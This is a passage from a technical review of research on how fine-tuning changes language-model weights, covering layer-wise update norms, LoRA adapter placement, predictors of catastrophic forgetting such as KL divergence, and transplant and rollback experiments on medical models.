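To measure weight changes, they fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset, which they don't name, and computed the norm of the combined update to W_q, W_k, W_v and W_o in each layer. In OLMo 2 13B, this norm was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. Layers with larger updates tended to have lower cosine similarity between the activations of the base and SFT models (a correlation of −0.79).

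These norms are very small. OLMo 2 13B has about 105 million attention weights per layer, so a norm of 0.05 to 0.10 means a typical weight moved 5 to 10 millionths. One Adam step at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move a weight further than that, and a typical weight in Altaf's Qwen SFT run moved 50 to 100 times as far. Unless the published formula leaves out some scaling, the profile comes from a very light fine-tune and may not resemble that of a released SFT model. The profile also leaves out the MLP, which holds about two-thirds of each layer's weights.

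The researchers then swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models to see which ones affected performance. In OLMo 2 13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. Several of the study's other measurements used 1,000 questions, and at that sample size these differences would amount to one, two and three questions.

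Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but note that the pattern recurs across datasets and models. They suggest that the middle layers absorb new knowledge without overwriting the old. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because if SFT barely changes a model's MMLU score, there is little change for any block of layers to explain. The swaps also seem to have used the developers' SFT checkpoints, whereas the norm profile came from the researchers' own fine-tunes.

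The LoRA experiments gave larger differences. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal segments and placed adapters on only some of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly the same. The table shows the best configuration they report for each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Layers with adapters | GSM8K score | Score with adapters on all layers |
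|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Second fifth | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Second to fourth fifths | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Second and third fifths | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The winning segment in the 7B model is below the middle by the paper's own numbering, although the paper calls it "upper-middle". The paper writes the segment as 01000, and in the same paragraph it calls 10000 the bottom of the model and 00001 the top, so the segment lies 20–40% of the way from the input to the output.

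Adapters at either end did worse. Training only the first fifth of the layers gave a score of 0.22 on the 13B model, and training only the last fifth gave 0.135 on the 1B model, compared with 0.19 for all layers. The researchers also split the 13B model into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first segment to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last.

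In these runs, the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. The size of the advantage is less certain. The abstract gives a gain of 10.2% on the 7B model, while the scores in the text differ by 9.5 points. The paper doesn't say how many questions were used to calculate those scores. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, a gap of 9.5 points would be about five standard errors, but on 100 questions it would be less than one and a half.

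The best-scoring segments also differ between models. Adapting fewer layers with the same number of parameters gives each adapter a higher rank, which changes how far LoRA moves the weights. With adapters on all layers, the 32B model scored only one point more than the 7B model, so something other than mathematical ability probably limited the scores, perhaps the answer format or short training.

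Zhao and colleagues describe the top layers as the main site of catastrophic forgetting. Their most direct evidence is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On prompts from the instruction-following test IFEval, OLMo 2 13B's perplexity was 14.53 before fine-tuning, 14.70 with adapters on all layers, 14.65 with adapters on the last fifth, 14.61 on the first fifth and 14.54 on the third and fourth fifths. These values differ by at most about 1%, and training the first fifth raised perplexity two-thirds as much as training the last. An adapter that changed the model less in general would also raise perplexity less, so these figures are weak evidence of where a serious capability loss would arise.

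### Where weights move and where performance depends on them

Billa tested whether the layers that change most are the best places for adapters. One set of runs adapted the layers that had changed most in earlier runs, and another adapted randomly chosen layers with the same number of trainable parameters. On Mamba, the state-space model, the most-changed layers gave a lower loss in five of six comparisons, sometimes by tiny margins (1.178 against 1.180 on language modelling). On BERT, the random layers did better on two of the three objectives.

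Placing smaller adapters on every layer beat both approaches in most cases. This seems to conflict with the middle layers' advantage on GSM8K, but Billa measured the fine-tuning loss, while Zhao and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy.

At each depth, Harada and colleagues correlated the size of the weight change with the overall gain in accuracy across their SFT models. The weight change was largest near the output, but the correlation peaked at about 60% of the depth. A correlation doesn't depend on the absolute size of the changes, so even very small changes in a layer can correlate strongly with accuracy. The correlation also doesn't show that the middle layers caused the gains, since some datasets may both improve the models more and change those layers more.

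Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, estimated importance more directly. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then applied edge attribution patching. This method estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would fall if a connection between two components carried the signal from a corrupted prompt.

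The 400 highest-scoring connections in each case were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. The scores are approximations, but corrupting the chosen connections hurt performance much more than corrupting random ones.

In the same study, fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different kind of task, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of the important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance. When investigating a capability loss, it may therefore be better to start with the components that the old ability relied on than with the layers that have the largest updates.

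### How a layer profile can mislead

Larger tensors tend to have larger absolute update norms. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the largest shifts in the embedding matrix and output head, followed by W_gate in the middle and late layers. The paper attributes this to the model adapting its token representations and predictions to Tibetan, which is plausible, but tensor size must also contribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the embedding matrix has about nine times as many weights as one W_gate, so its update norm would be about three times as large if every weight changed by the same amount.

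The paper also finds that the per-layer changes during continued pretraining and SFT are almost perfectly correlated (about 1.0), and infers that SFT stayed largely within the subspace that pretraining had established. The correlation appears to compare lists of norms. If so, it can't show that SFT stayed in that subspace, because two unrelated updates would have similar lists if the same large tensors dominated both.

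Profiles of attention weights alone can differ from profiles of whole layers. Suppose the norm of the attention update grows from 0.05 in an early layer to 0.10 in a late one, while the norm of the MLP update shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20. The norm for the whole layer then falls from 0.30 to 0.22. In the Nemotron fine-tune, attention accounted for 6% of the stored update's energy. The input matrices of the Mamba layers, which do a job similar to attention's, accounted for 52%, and the shared experts, which are MLPs that process every token, accounted for 43%.

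Zhao and colleagues plot only absolute changes, so the rise in OLMo 2 13B could also flatten or reverse when measured as a relative norm if the late attention matrices were larger before fine-tuning.

Updates of equal size can also disturb the next layer by very different amounts, because the norm of the running sum varies from layer to layer. Suppose the norm is 10 after layer 5 and 100 after layer 30, and the updates to those two layers each add a vector of norm 1 to the sum. That vector is 10% as large as what layer 6 reads, but only 1% as large as what layer 31 reads.

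Growth in the running sum also exaggerates late changes in activations. In OLMo 2 32B, the distance between the average activations of the base and SFT models was less than 1 in most layers and more than 12 in the last five, but the activations also became much larger near the end. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ignores overall scale, fell only from above 0.98 to about 0.94.

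Even scale-free measures can give different profiles. Billa reports that 100% of the change in OPT-125M, measured by CKA, occurred in the final layer, but CKA is barely affected by small changes. By Procrustes distance, the final layer accounted for 56% of the total change across the seven depths in the ordinary language-modelling run.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared Gemma 3 1B's activations before and after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The cosine similarities were 0.996, 0.992 and 0.960 at layers 7, 13 and 22. Chopra also broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's activations. The cosine similarities between the feature vectors were 0.874, 0.830 and 0.557 at the same layers. The change was greatest at layer 22 by both measures, but it looks drastic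 only in the feature vectors.

### What a layer profile does support

Comparing two regimes removes some of these problems. For any one matrix, A and B share the base norm, the number of weights and the position in the network, so all three cancel in the ratio

‖ΔW_B‖ / ‖ΔW_A‖

In the earlier two-layer example, the ratio is 1 in layer 1 and 0.25 in layer 2, whether the norms are absolute or relative. A and B therefore moved layer 1 equally far, but A moved layer 2 four times as far as B did. Differences in training recipe do not cancel in the ratio, so layer-wise learning rates, frozen layers and adapter placement can all produce a bump in it. Training each regime with a second seed would show whether the bump repeats.

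If regime B lost an ability and the ratio of its update norm to A's peaks in a few layers, it is reasonable to start by restoring base weights in those layers and in any that the ability is known to depend on. A high ratio doesn't make a layer more likely to have caused the loss than a layer with a ratio of 1, where B may have moved the same distance as A but in a more harmful direction. A profile can rule out a layer only if B's weights there are identical to the base model's.

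## Why do an update's size and direction not tell you its effect on a capability?

An update affects an ability by changing the weights that the ability relies on, and a norm or cosine doesn't show which weights those are. For example, regime B's update could be twice the size of regime A's and have a cosine of 0.1 with it whether or not B had lost an ability.

### The loss of one task near the base weights

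Let L(θ) be the model's loss on one task, for example a set of maths problems with worked solutions, and let θ be all the base weights in one vector. For a small update Δ, the loss after fine-tuning is roughly

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the task's loss, the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. This second-order Taylor expansion becomes inaccurate for large updates, so it is only a rough guide for an update that moves the weights by 10% of their norm.

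The first term is positive if the update points in a direction that raises the task's loss, negative if it points in one that lowers it, and zero if it is at right angles to the gradient g. The second term depends on the curvature along the update. If no small change to the weights would make the base model much better at the task, g is close to zero and the change in loss depends mainly on the curvature. A small update in a high-curvature direction can then do more damage than a large update in a low-curvature one.

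Writing the update as Δ = r·u, where r is its norm and u has length 1, separates the size from the direction:

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ r·(g·u) + ½ r²·(uᵀHu)

The norm of an update gives its size r, but not g·u or uᵀHu, the slope and curvature of the capability's loss function along the update's direction u. The cosine between two regimes' updates measures how closely u_A and u_B align, but not how either direction relates to the gradient g or the Hessian H.

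Every task has its own g and H, so an update with a single norm affects each task differently. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news passages. The model's score on questions about the new facts rose from 15% to 41%. Its scores fell from 50% to 24% on hard maths problems, from 81% to 66% on the instruction-following test IFEval, and from 79% to 70% on the programming test HumanEval. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over several steps, its score rose by about one point.

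The paper finds that the abilities that fell most were the ones the developers' post-training had raised most. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, and it ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 for the four models in the study. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained model's score, so any error in that score inflates the correlation a little.

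### A model with two weights

A simple example is a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that both equal 1 before fine-tuning, and a task that uses only w₁. The model's output is w₁·x and the correct output is x, so the squared-error loss at x = 1 is ½(w₁ − 1)². At the base weights, the gradient is zero and the loss curves only along w₁.

| Update | Norm | Cosine with (0, 0.5) | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
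| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The first two updates have equal norms, but only the second halves the output. The first and third have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet only the third harms the task. The first and fourth point in opposite directions, yet both are harmless. The last is a fifth the size of the first but does more damage.

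Two updates with a high cosine similarity can still differ substantially. If they have the same norm r and a cosine of c, the distance between them is r·√(2(1 − c)), which is 20% of their norm at a cosine of 0.98. If the loss on some task changes steeply in the direction of that difference, the two models can perform very differently on the task.

Layer profiles have the same limitation. If the two weights belonged to different layers, the profile of the update (−0.1, 0.5) would peak at the second layer, where the update changes nothing the task needs.

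### Rescaling that leaves the function alone

Some weight changes have no effect on any task. In the gated MLP described earlier, doubling W_up and halving W_down leaves the output the same for every input because the two factors cancel. If the two matrices started with equal norms, their joint relative update norm is √(1.25/2), or 79%, far more than in ordinary instruction tuning. The attention matrices W_v and W_o allow the same rescaling.

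A model with two weights can have the output w₁·w₂·x. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) is an update of (1, −0.5), and it leaves the output the same. The update (1, 0.5) has the same norm, but it moves the weights to (2, 1.5) and triples the output.

Undoing only one of the two changes would break this model, since the output is half the correct value at (1, 0.5) and double at (2, 1). The effects of separate layers therefore don't simply add up. In the expansion, the first term is a sum over layers, but the second contains a term for every pair:

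½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ Σ_l Σ_m Δ_lᵀ·H_lm·Δ_m

Rescaling also changes how sensitive a model is to later updates. The weight pairs (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) compute the same function, but subtracting 0.05 from the second weight halves the output of the first pair and lowers the output of the second by 5%. The same absolute change can therefore do very different damage to two models that behave identically.

Real training probably rescales the weights only a little in this way. The loss is constant along a rescaling, so its gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with tiny steps would not rescale the weights at all. Adam can, because it scales each weight's step separately, and larger steps also cause some drift. Doubling a whole matrix is an extreme case, but it shows that no threshold on the relative norm can guarantee that a model's behaviour has changed.

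### Noise with the same norm as a real update

Altaf tested how much an update's direction matters by replacing a real update with a random one. For each attention and MLP matrix in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, he drew a random matrix and scaled it to the norm of that matrix's real post-training update. Over the whole model, the real update's norm was about 13% of the weights' norm. He added the random matrices to the base model and tested it on all 1,319 GSM8K problems.

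| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base plus random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base plus random directions with the real update's singular values | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (base plus the real update) | 64.5% |
| Instruct model plus random update | 11.9% |

The noisy base models and the instruct model have the same update norm in every attention and MLP matrix, so their layer profiles are identical. The update in the third row also has the same singular values as the real update, so the two match on every rank measure. The orientation of the update makes the difference between a working assistant and a model that fails at nearly all the problems.

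The expansion gives a rough explanation. A random update in d dimensions is almost at right angles to any gradient, so the first term nearly vanishes. The second term averages

½ r² · tr(H)/d

where tr(H)/d is the average curvature over all directions. In the first two-weight example, a random update of norm 0.5 would cause an average loss of 0.0625, halfway between the harmless update and the one that halves the output. Noise moves the weights along steep and flat directions alike, while training can find a direction that suits the task.

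Part of the difference in scores comes from the limit on answer length, which the noisy base models hit in 29–59% of cases, compared with 5% for the original. But only 7–8% of the answers they finished were right, compared with 63% for the original, so their mathematical ability was also badly damaged.

The comparison between the base and instruct models is less exact, because Altaf gave the base model eight worked examples and the instruct model its usual chat format. With the worked examples, the base model plus the real update scored only 19.9%. Most of its answers hit the length limit, and this version also lacked the post-training changes to the embeddings. It got 42% of its finished answers right.

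The order was different for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. The base model's perplexity was 18.1, and it rose to 33.1 with either kind of random update and to 50.1 with the real one. At the same norm, the real update was therefore better than noise for solving maths problems but worse for predicting Wikipedia text. The experiment covers one small model, but that is enough to refute a general rule linking the size of an update to the damage it does.

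### Shrinking the update without turning it

Altaf also shrank the real update by multiplying each matrix's update by a single factor, 0.75 on average, which kept its direction in each matrix. On GSM8K, this raised pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, by 3.4 points to 65.8% (95% interval for the gain 2.4 to 4.5 points).

An update can be too large for a task even when its direction is useful. If t is the scaling factor, with t = 0 for the base model and t = 1 for the full update, the change in loss is approximately

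t·(g·Δ) + ½ t²·(ΔᵀHΔ)

When the first term is negative and the curvature is positive, this is a parabola that falls and then rises. Its lowest point, at t = −(g·Δ)/(ΔᵀHΔ), differs between tasks. For GSM8K, the full update seems to have gone past it.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the same scaling lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points to 22.9%. The interval runs from a 7.1-point loss to a 0.9-point gain, so the result is compatible with no change. The chance of getting at least one right answer in four attempts rose from 46.6% to 54.0%. Altaf interprets this as a change in behaviour rather than a clear improvement, and warns that one such result could easily arise by chance among about thirty comparisons.

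Two updates with equal norms can also have different effects when they come from the same training run. Altaf made the update just as small by halving only its weaker directions, and the gain on GSM8K was 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts until it failed to recall many old ones. Removing the strongest direction of each matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random matrix of the same norm had no effect.

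### The channels that move and the channels that respond

Models can also be compared more finely, by channel. A channel is one output of a weight matrix, computed from one row of weights. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths specialist, with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran both models on the same questions and measured how much each channel's activation differed, averaged over the tokens of the answers. They treated the 1% of channels that differed most, 17,505 in all, as specific to maths.

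They then ranked the channels by the size of the difference between the two models' weights and again took the top 1%. The two sets overlapped by only 3.8–5.6%:

| Questions | Overlap of the two top-1% sets |
|---|---|
| English maths | 4.7% |
| English science | 5.4% |
| Arabic maths | 5.6% |
| Arabic science | 3.8% |
| Expected by chance | 1.0% |

About 95% of the channels whose activations changed most were not among those whose weights changed most. The overlap is still four to six times what chance would give, so there is some relationship.

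As with whole matrices, a channel can respond strongly even if its weights have not changed, because earlier layers have changed its input. A large change to its weights can also have no effect by itself on a task, if the change is orthogonal to the inputs that the task produces.

Several things limit what the exact percentages show. Jin and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with each other, not with their common base. A large difference in activation doesn't prove that a channel matters to the answer, and channels with large activations have more room to differ. The ranking by weights may also favour channels with long rows, just as absolute norms favour large matrices.

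A different measure gives a similar result. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* estimated how necessary each attention head of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was by disrupting it and recording the drop in the probability of the right answer. It compared this with how much training had changed the head's part in the circuit. The correlation was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL, neither clearly different from zero, so training did not tend to change the more important heads more than the others.

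### Which measurements predict forgetting?

A quantity other than the norm may predict forgetting better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues searched for one that would predict it whatever the training method. Testing many candidates takes hundreds of runs, so they did most of the testing on a small three-layer image classifier.

They first trained the network on two tasks, classifying handwritten digits and classifying pictures of clothing. For the digits, it only had to name a digit of the right parity, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, using either RL or SFT, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. RL rewarded any correct answer, while the SFT labels followed one arbitrary choice, such as 0 for every even digit, so the two methods could solve the task in different ways.

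For each method, the researchers collected about 500 models by varying the learning rate, schedule and length of training. They fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each candidate measure. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from base to fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
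| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L2 norm weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 and L2 | 0.52 and 0.55 |

All the output measures used the new task's inputs. The KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than any weight measure in the table, which doesn't include the plain Frobenius norm. Shenfeld and colleagues report both large weight changes without forgetting and small weight changes with it.

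The Fisher-weighted norm did no better than the largest singular value, which is a little surprising. The Fisher matrix describes how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to each weight and is often used to approximate the Hessian, so a norm weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix should resemble the curvature term in the expansion. Researchers often keep only the diagonal of this matrix, which ignores interactions between weights, and some of the learning rates may have moved the network too far for the expansion to hold. The paper doesn't report whether either was the cause.

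KL divergence is itself related to a weighted norm. It is zero when the update is zero and can't be negative, so its first-order term vanishes, and for a small update

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher matrix on the new task's inputs. This measure ignores any movement that leaves the outputs alone, including the rescalings described above. But its weighting comes from the new task. It should predict damage to an old ability only if the two tasks are sensitive to similar changes in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they have no mechanistic explanation for why the prediction works.

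They also tested the idea by changing the KL divergence directly. They worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs and trained on those with SFT, and this network forgot less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as RL. In the small network, then, the target outputs mattered more than the training algorithm.

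One of their measurements is close to the first term of the expansion. At each training step, they computed the cosine between the weight update and the gradient of the loss on clothing pictures. Steps that produced a larger KL divergence on the digits tended to point more in the direction that raised the clothing loss.

The evidence is weaker for language models, because Shenfeld and colleagues report R² values for weight changes only for the small network. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six other benchmarks. There they report an R² of 0.71 between KL divergence and forgetting.

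Their RL updates looked sparse only because of bf16 rounding, and the models performed just as well after training in fp32.

Later studies give mixed evidence on how general the KL result is. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting, while GRPO and the paper's own method had low values of both. This supports the result, but only weakly, because it compares just three methods.

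*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports the opposite. Its RL model kept more of its old abilities than its SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. However, the paper measured the divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Its RL run also continued from the SFT model, so the two methods started from different models.

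*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* tested the prediction with two models, two sets of documents and two old abilities:

| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting on IFEval | Correlation with forgetting on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News passages | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical texts | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News passages | +0.51 | +0.50 |
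| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical texts | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The paper presents the negative values as a challenge to *RL's Razor*, but none of the correlations is significant at the usual 5% level. Each comes from six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. The results don't confirm the prediction or give strong evidence against it.

Two other papers suggest that the choice between RL and SFT doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found more forgetting with SFT than with RL in language models, but in a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, SFT could forget less if the starting distribution had a single peak. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models with SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B, which comes from the same family as the teacher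 and beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond. The paper attributes the difference to how well the teacher's solutions match the student. This fits the idea that training on outputs far from the model's own does more damage.

### When a larger update does mean more forgetting

The norm can still be a reasonable predictor when runs move the weights in about the same direction and differ mainly in how far they go. In that case, g·u and uᵀHu are roughly constant. If g is also small and the curvature is positive, the increase in loss on an old task grows roughly with the square of the norm, so an update twice as large raises the loss about four times as much.

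Learning-rate experiments fit this pattern. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages at five learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The IFEval score fell sharply as the rate rose, by 14.9 points at the highest rate. A run that the researchers chose for its limited forgetting scored 76.7% on IFEval and 45.2% on maths, compared with 65.8% and 24.5% for the run that learned the most. It scored 4.6 points lower than that run on the new facts. The paper doesn't measure the weight updates, but a higher learning rate on the same data will normally move the weights further.

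The relationship does not hold across training regimes in the same study. In the paper's own method, a frozen copy of the model reads the text before a sentence, and the model learns to predict the sentence as the copy does, without reading that text itself. At the highest learning rate, the model trained this way lost only 8.4 points on IFEval and learned more of the new facts than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

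LoRA, which usually moves the weights less than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, also gave mixed results. After training on the news passages, the LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on IFEval, ten points more than the fully fine-tuned version. After training on the biomedical texts, it scored slightly lower than the fully fine-tuned version on IFEval and 5.3 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

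Even within one run, more training doesn't always mean more forgetting. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of fictional people, with a separate list of answers for each group. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered even though the fine-tuning data contained none of those facts, and then declined slowly. A higher learning rate made the initial collapse deeper.

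The researchers trace the collapse to a shift that moves the internal vectors for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts remain in the network, but the model can't retrieve them. Once it has learned the new facts, its normalisation layers cause training to undo much of the shift. Changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the slow decline. The partial recovery would have been hard to predict from the size of the update alone.

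In OLMo 2 1B, recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts gave invented people random employers, cities and languages. When the new facts matched real products to their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helped predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful. The two kinds of facts also differed in other ways.

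The norm is therefore most useful for comparing runs that share a base model, data, loss and set of trainable matrices, and differ only in learning rate, training length or a scaling factor applied afterwards. Even then, it helps to check that the updates point in similar directions, because changing the learning rate can also change their direction, as it did in the study by Nikolich and colleagues. Estimating a capability from the norm also requires measuring that capability in several of the runs to find how quickly it falls as the norm grows. The resulting curve can give a rough estimate for another run in the same regime, but not for a run in a different one.

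For two different regimes, it is better to bring the lost ability into the calculation. Running the model on examples of that ability gives the gradient g, and the dot product g_l·Δ_l gives a first-order estimate of each layer's effect. This costs about as much as one training step per batch of examples. Averaging the gradient along the straight line from the base to the fine-tuned weights removes the need for the small-update approximation:

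L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(θ + tΔ)·Δ dt

The integral splits into one contribution per layer, and these add up exactly to the total change in loss. A single layer's contribution can still be misleading. For example, when the weights of the product model go from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), its function doesn't change, but the same calculation on its output gives +0.75 for the first weight and −0.75 for the second.

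## Which experiments test whether changed weights carry a capability loss?

To find out which weight changes cause a capability loss, researchers build models that contain only part of the update and test whether the capability is still missing. This needs no further training, because each model combines the weights of two existing checkpoints.

### Adding and removing parts of an update

Let S be some part of the weights, for example all the MLP matrices, and let ΔW_S be the update with every entry outside S set to zero. Most experiments use one of these mixtures:

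Interpolation: W_base + t·ΔW

Transplant: W_base + ΔW_S

Rollback: W_base + ΔW − ΔW_S

Interpolation adds the whole update to the base weights, scaled by a factor t between 0 and 1. It is the weakest test, because it shows how quickly an ability falls as the update grows but not which weights are responsible. At t = 1 it gives the fine-tuned model, unless the experimenter has left some tensors out of the update. In that case, the score at t = 1 shows whether the included tensors carry the loss.

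A transplant adds S alone to the base model to test whether S is sufficient to cause the loss. If restoring the base weights in S (a rollback) brings the ability back, S was necessary for the loss. Zhao and colleagues ran tests of this kind by swapping blocks between base and SFT models. In an early example, *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues grafted about 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model and recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance.

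A part can pass either test just because it contains most of the update. A matched control repeats the test with a random part of the same update that has the same number of parameters or the same energy. If random parts do as well as S, the result reflects how much of the update was included, not which part. Altaf used a different control, which replaced the update's values with random ones of equal norm.

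### Why a part can pass one test and fail the other

Rolling back S gives the same model as transplanting everything except S. So if the update has only two parts, such as attention and MLP, there are only four models to test: the base, the base with either part alone, and the base with both.

Let a be the share of the loss that the attention part causes by itself, and m the share that the MLP part causes by itself. Adding both parts causes the whole loss, so

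a + m + c = 1

where c is the interaction between them. Transplanting the MLP part causes a loss of m. Rolling it back leaves a, so it removes m + c. The two tests agree only if c is zero.

| Case | a | m | c | Loss caused by transplanting the MLP part | Loss removed by rolling it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Both parts needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
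| Either part enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

Transplants alone would not reveal the MLP part's role in the second case, and rollbacks alone would not reveal it in the third.

### An audit of two medical models

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) applies all of these tests to two public medical models, MedGemma-4B (derived from Google's Gemma 3 4B) and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). The researchers mainly looked for the weights responsible for the medical gain, but they also tracked some abilities that got worse.

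On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, MedGemma answered 153 more correctly than Gemma (58.2% against 49.8%), and HuatuoGPT answered 82 more correctly than Qwen (69.3% against 64.8%). The researchers report each mixed model's gain over its base model as a share of the medical model's gain, so the base model scores 0 and the medical model scores 1.

They first subtracted the weights of the two models in each pair. In the Qwen pair, the MLP matrices hold 87.4% of the parameters and 87.8% of the update energy, so a typical MLP weight moved about as far as a typical attention weight. In the Gemma pair, attention has 16.7% of the parameters but 35.0% of the energy, so a typical attention weight moved about 1.6 times as far as a typical MLP weight. Gemma's relative norms are also large, at 24–37% across the seven matrix types, compared with 6–13% for most of the instruction-tuned models Altaf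 measured.

One of the audit's layer tables is probably wrong. It lists relative changes of about 1.2 to 1.3 for the decoder layers that changed most, but no single decoder matrix changed by more than 0.85, and a ratio pooled over several matrices can't exceed the largest of their separate ratios. The table seems to combine the 27 layers of MedGemma's image encoder with the decoder layers that have the same numbers. All eight layers it lists have numbers below 27.

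The behavioural tests cover only the decoder's attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the output head. Adding the whole update to these matrices to the base model recovered 0.974 of the medical gain in the Gemma pair and 1.183 in the Qwen pair. The Qwen mixture answered 97 more questions correctly than its base, a larger gain than HuatuoGPT's, but the interval for the recovered fraction, 0.962 to 1.547, includes 1. The updates to the audited matrices are therefore enough to produce the gain in both pairs.

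### Do the MLP matrices carry the medical gain?

The researchers then transplanted the MLP matrices alone and compared them with random sets of matrices. Each control value is the average over ten random draws.

| Part added to the base at full strength | Gemma pair, share of gain | Qwen pair, share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| All decoder matrices | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP matrices | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random matrices, same parameter count | 0.814 | 1.115 |
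| Random matrices, same energy | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random matrices, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |

In the controls, random parts with the same number of parameters as the MLP did slightly better in both pairs, so the Qwen result does not prove that the MLP carries the medical knowledge. The researchers conclude that the MLP is partly sufficient for the gain but that no family of matrices uniquely explains it.

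The random controls overlap heavily with the MLP weights they are compared with. A random 87.4% of Qwen's parameters leaves out only 12.6%, so at least 86% of it must consist of MLP weights. The experiment therefore compares leaving out attention with leaving out a random part of the same size. In the Qwen pair, leaving out attention removed 0.16 of the medical gain, while leaving out a random part removed 0.07. In the Gemma pair, the losses were 0.28 and 0.16. Attention therefore contributed more to the gain than an average part of the same size.

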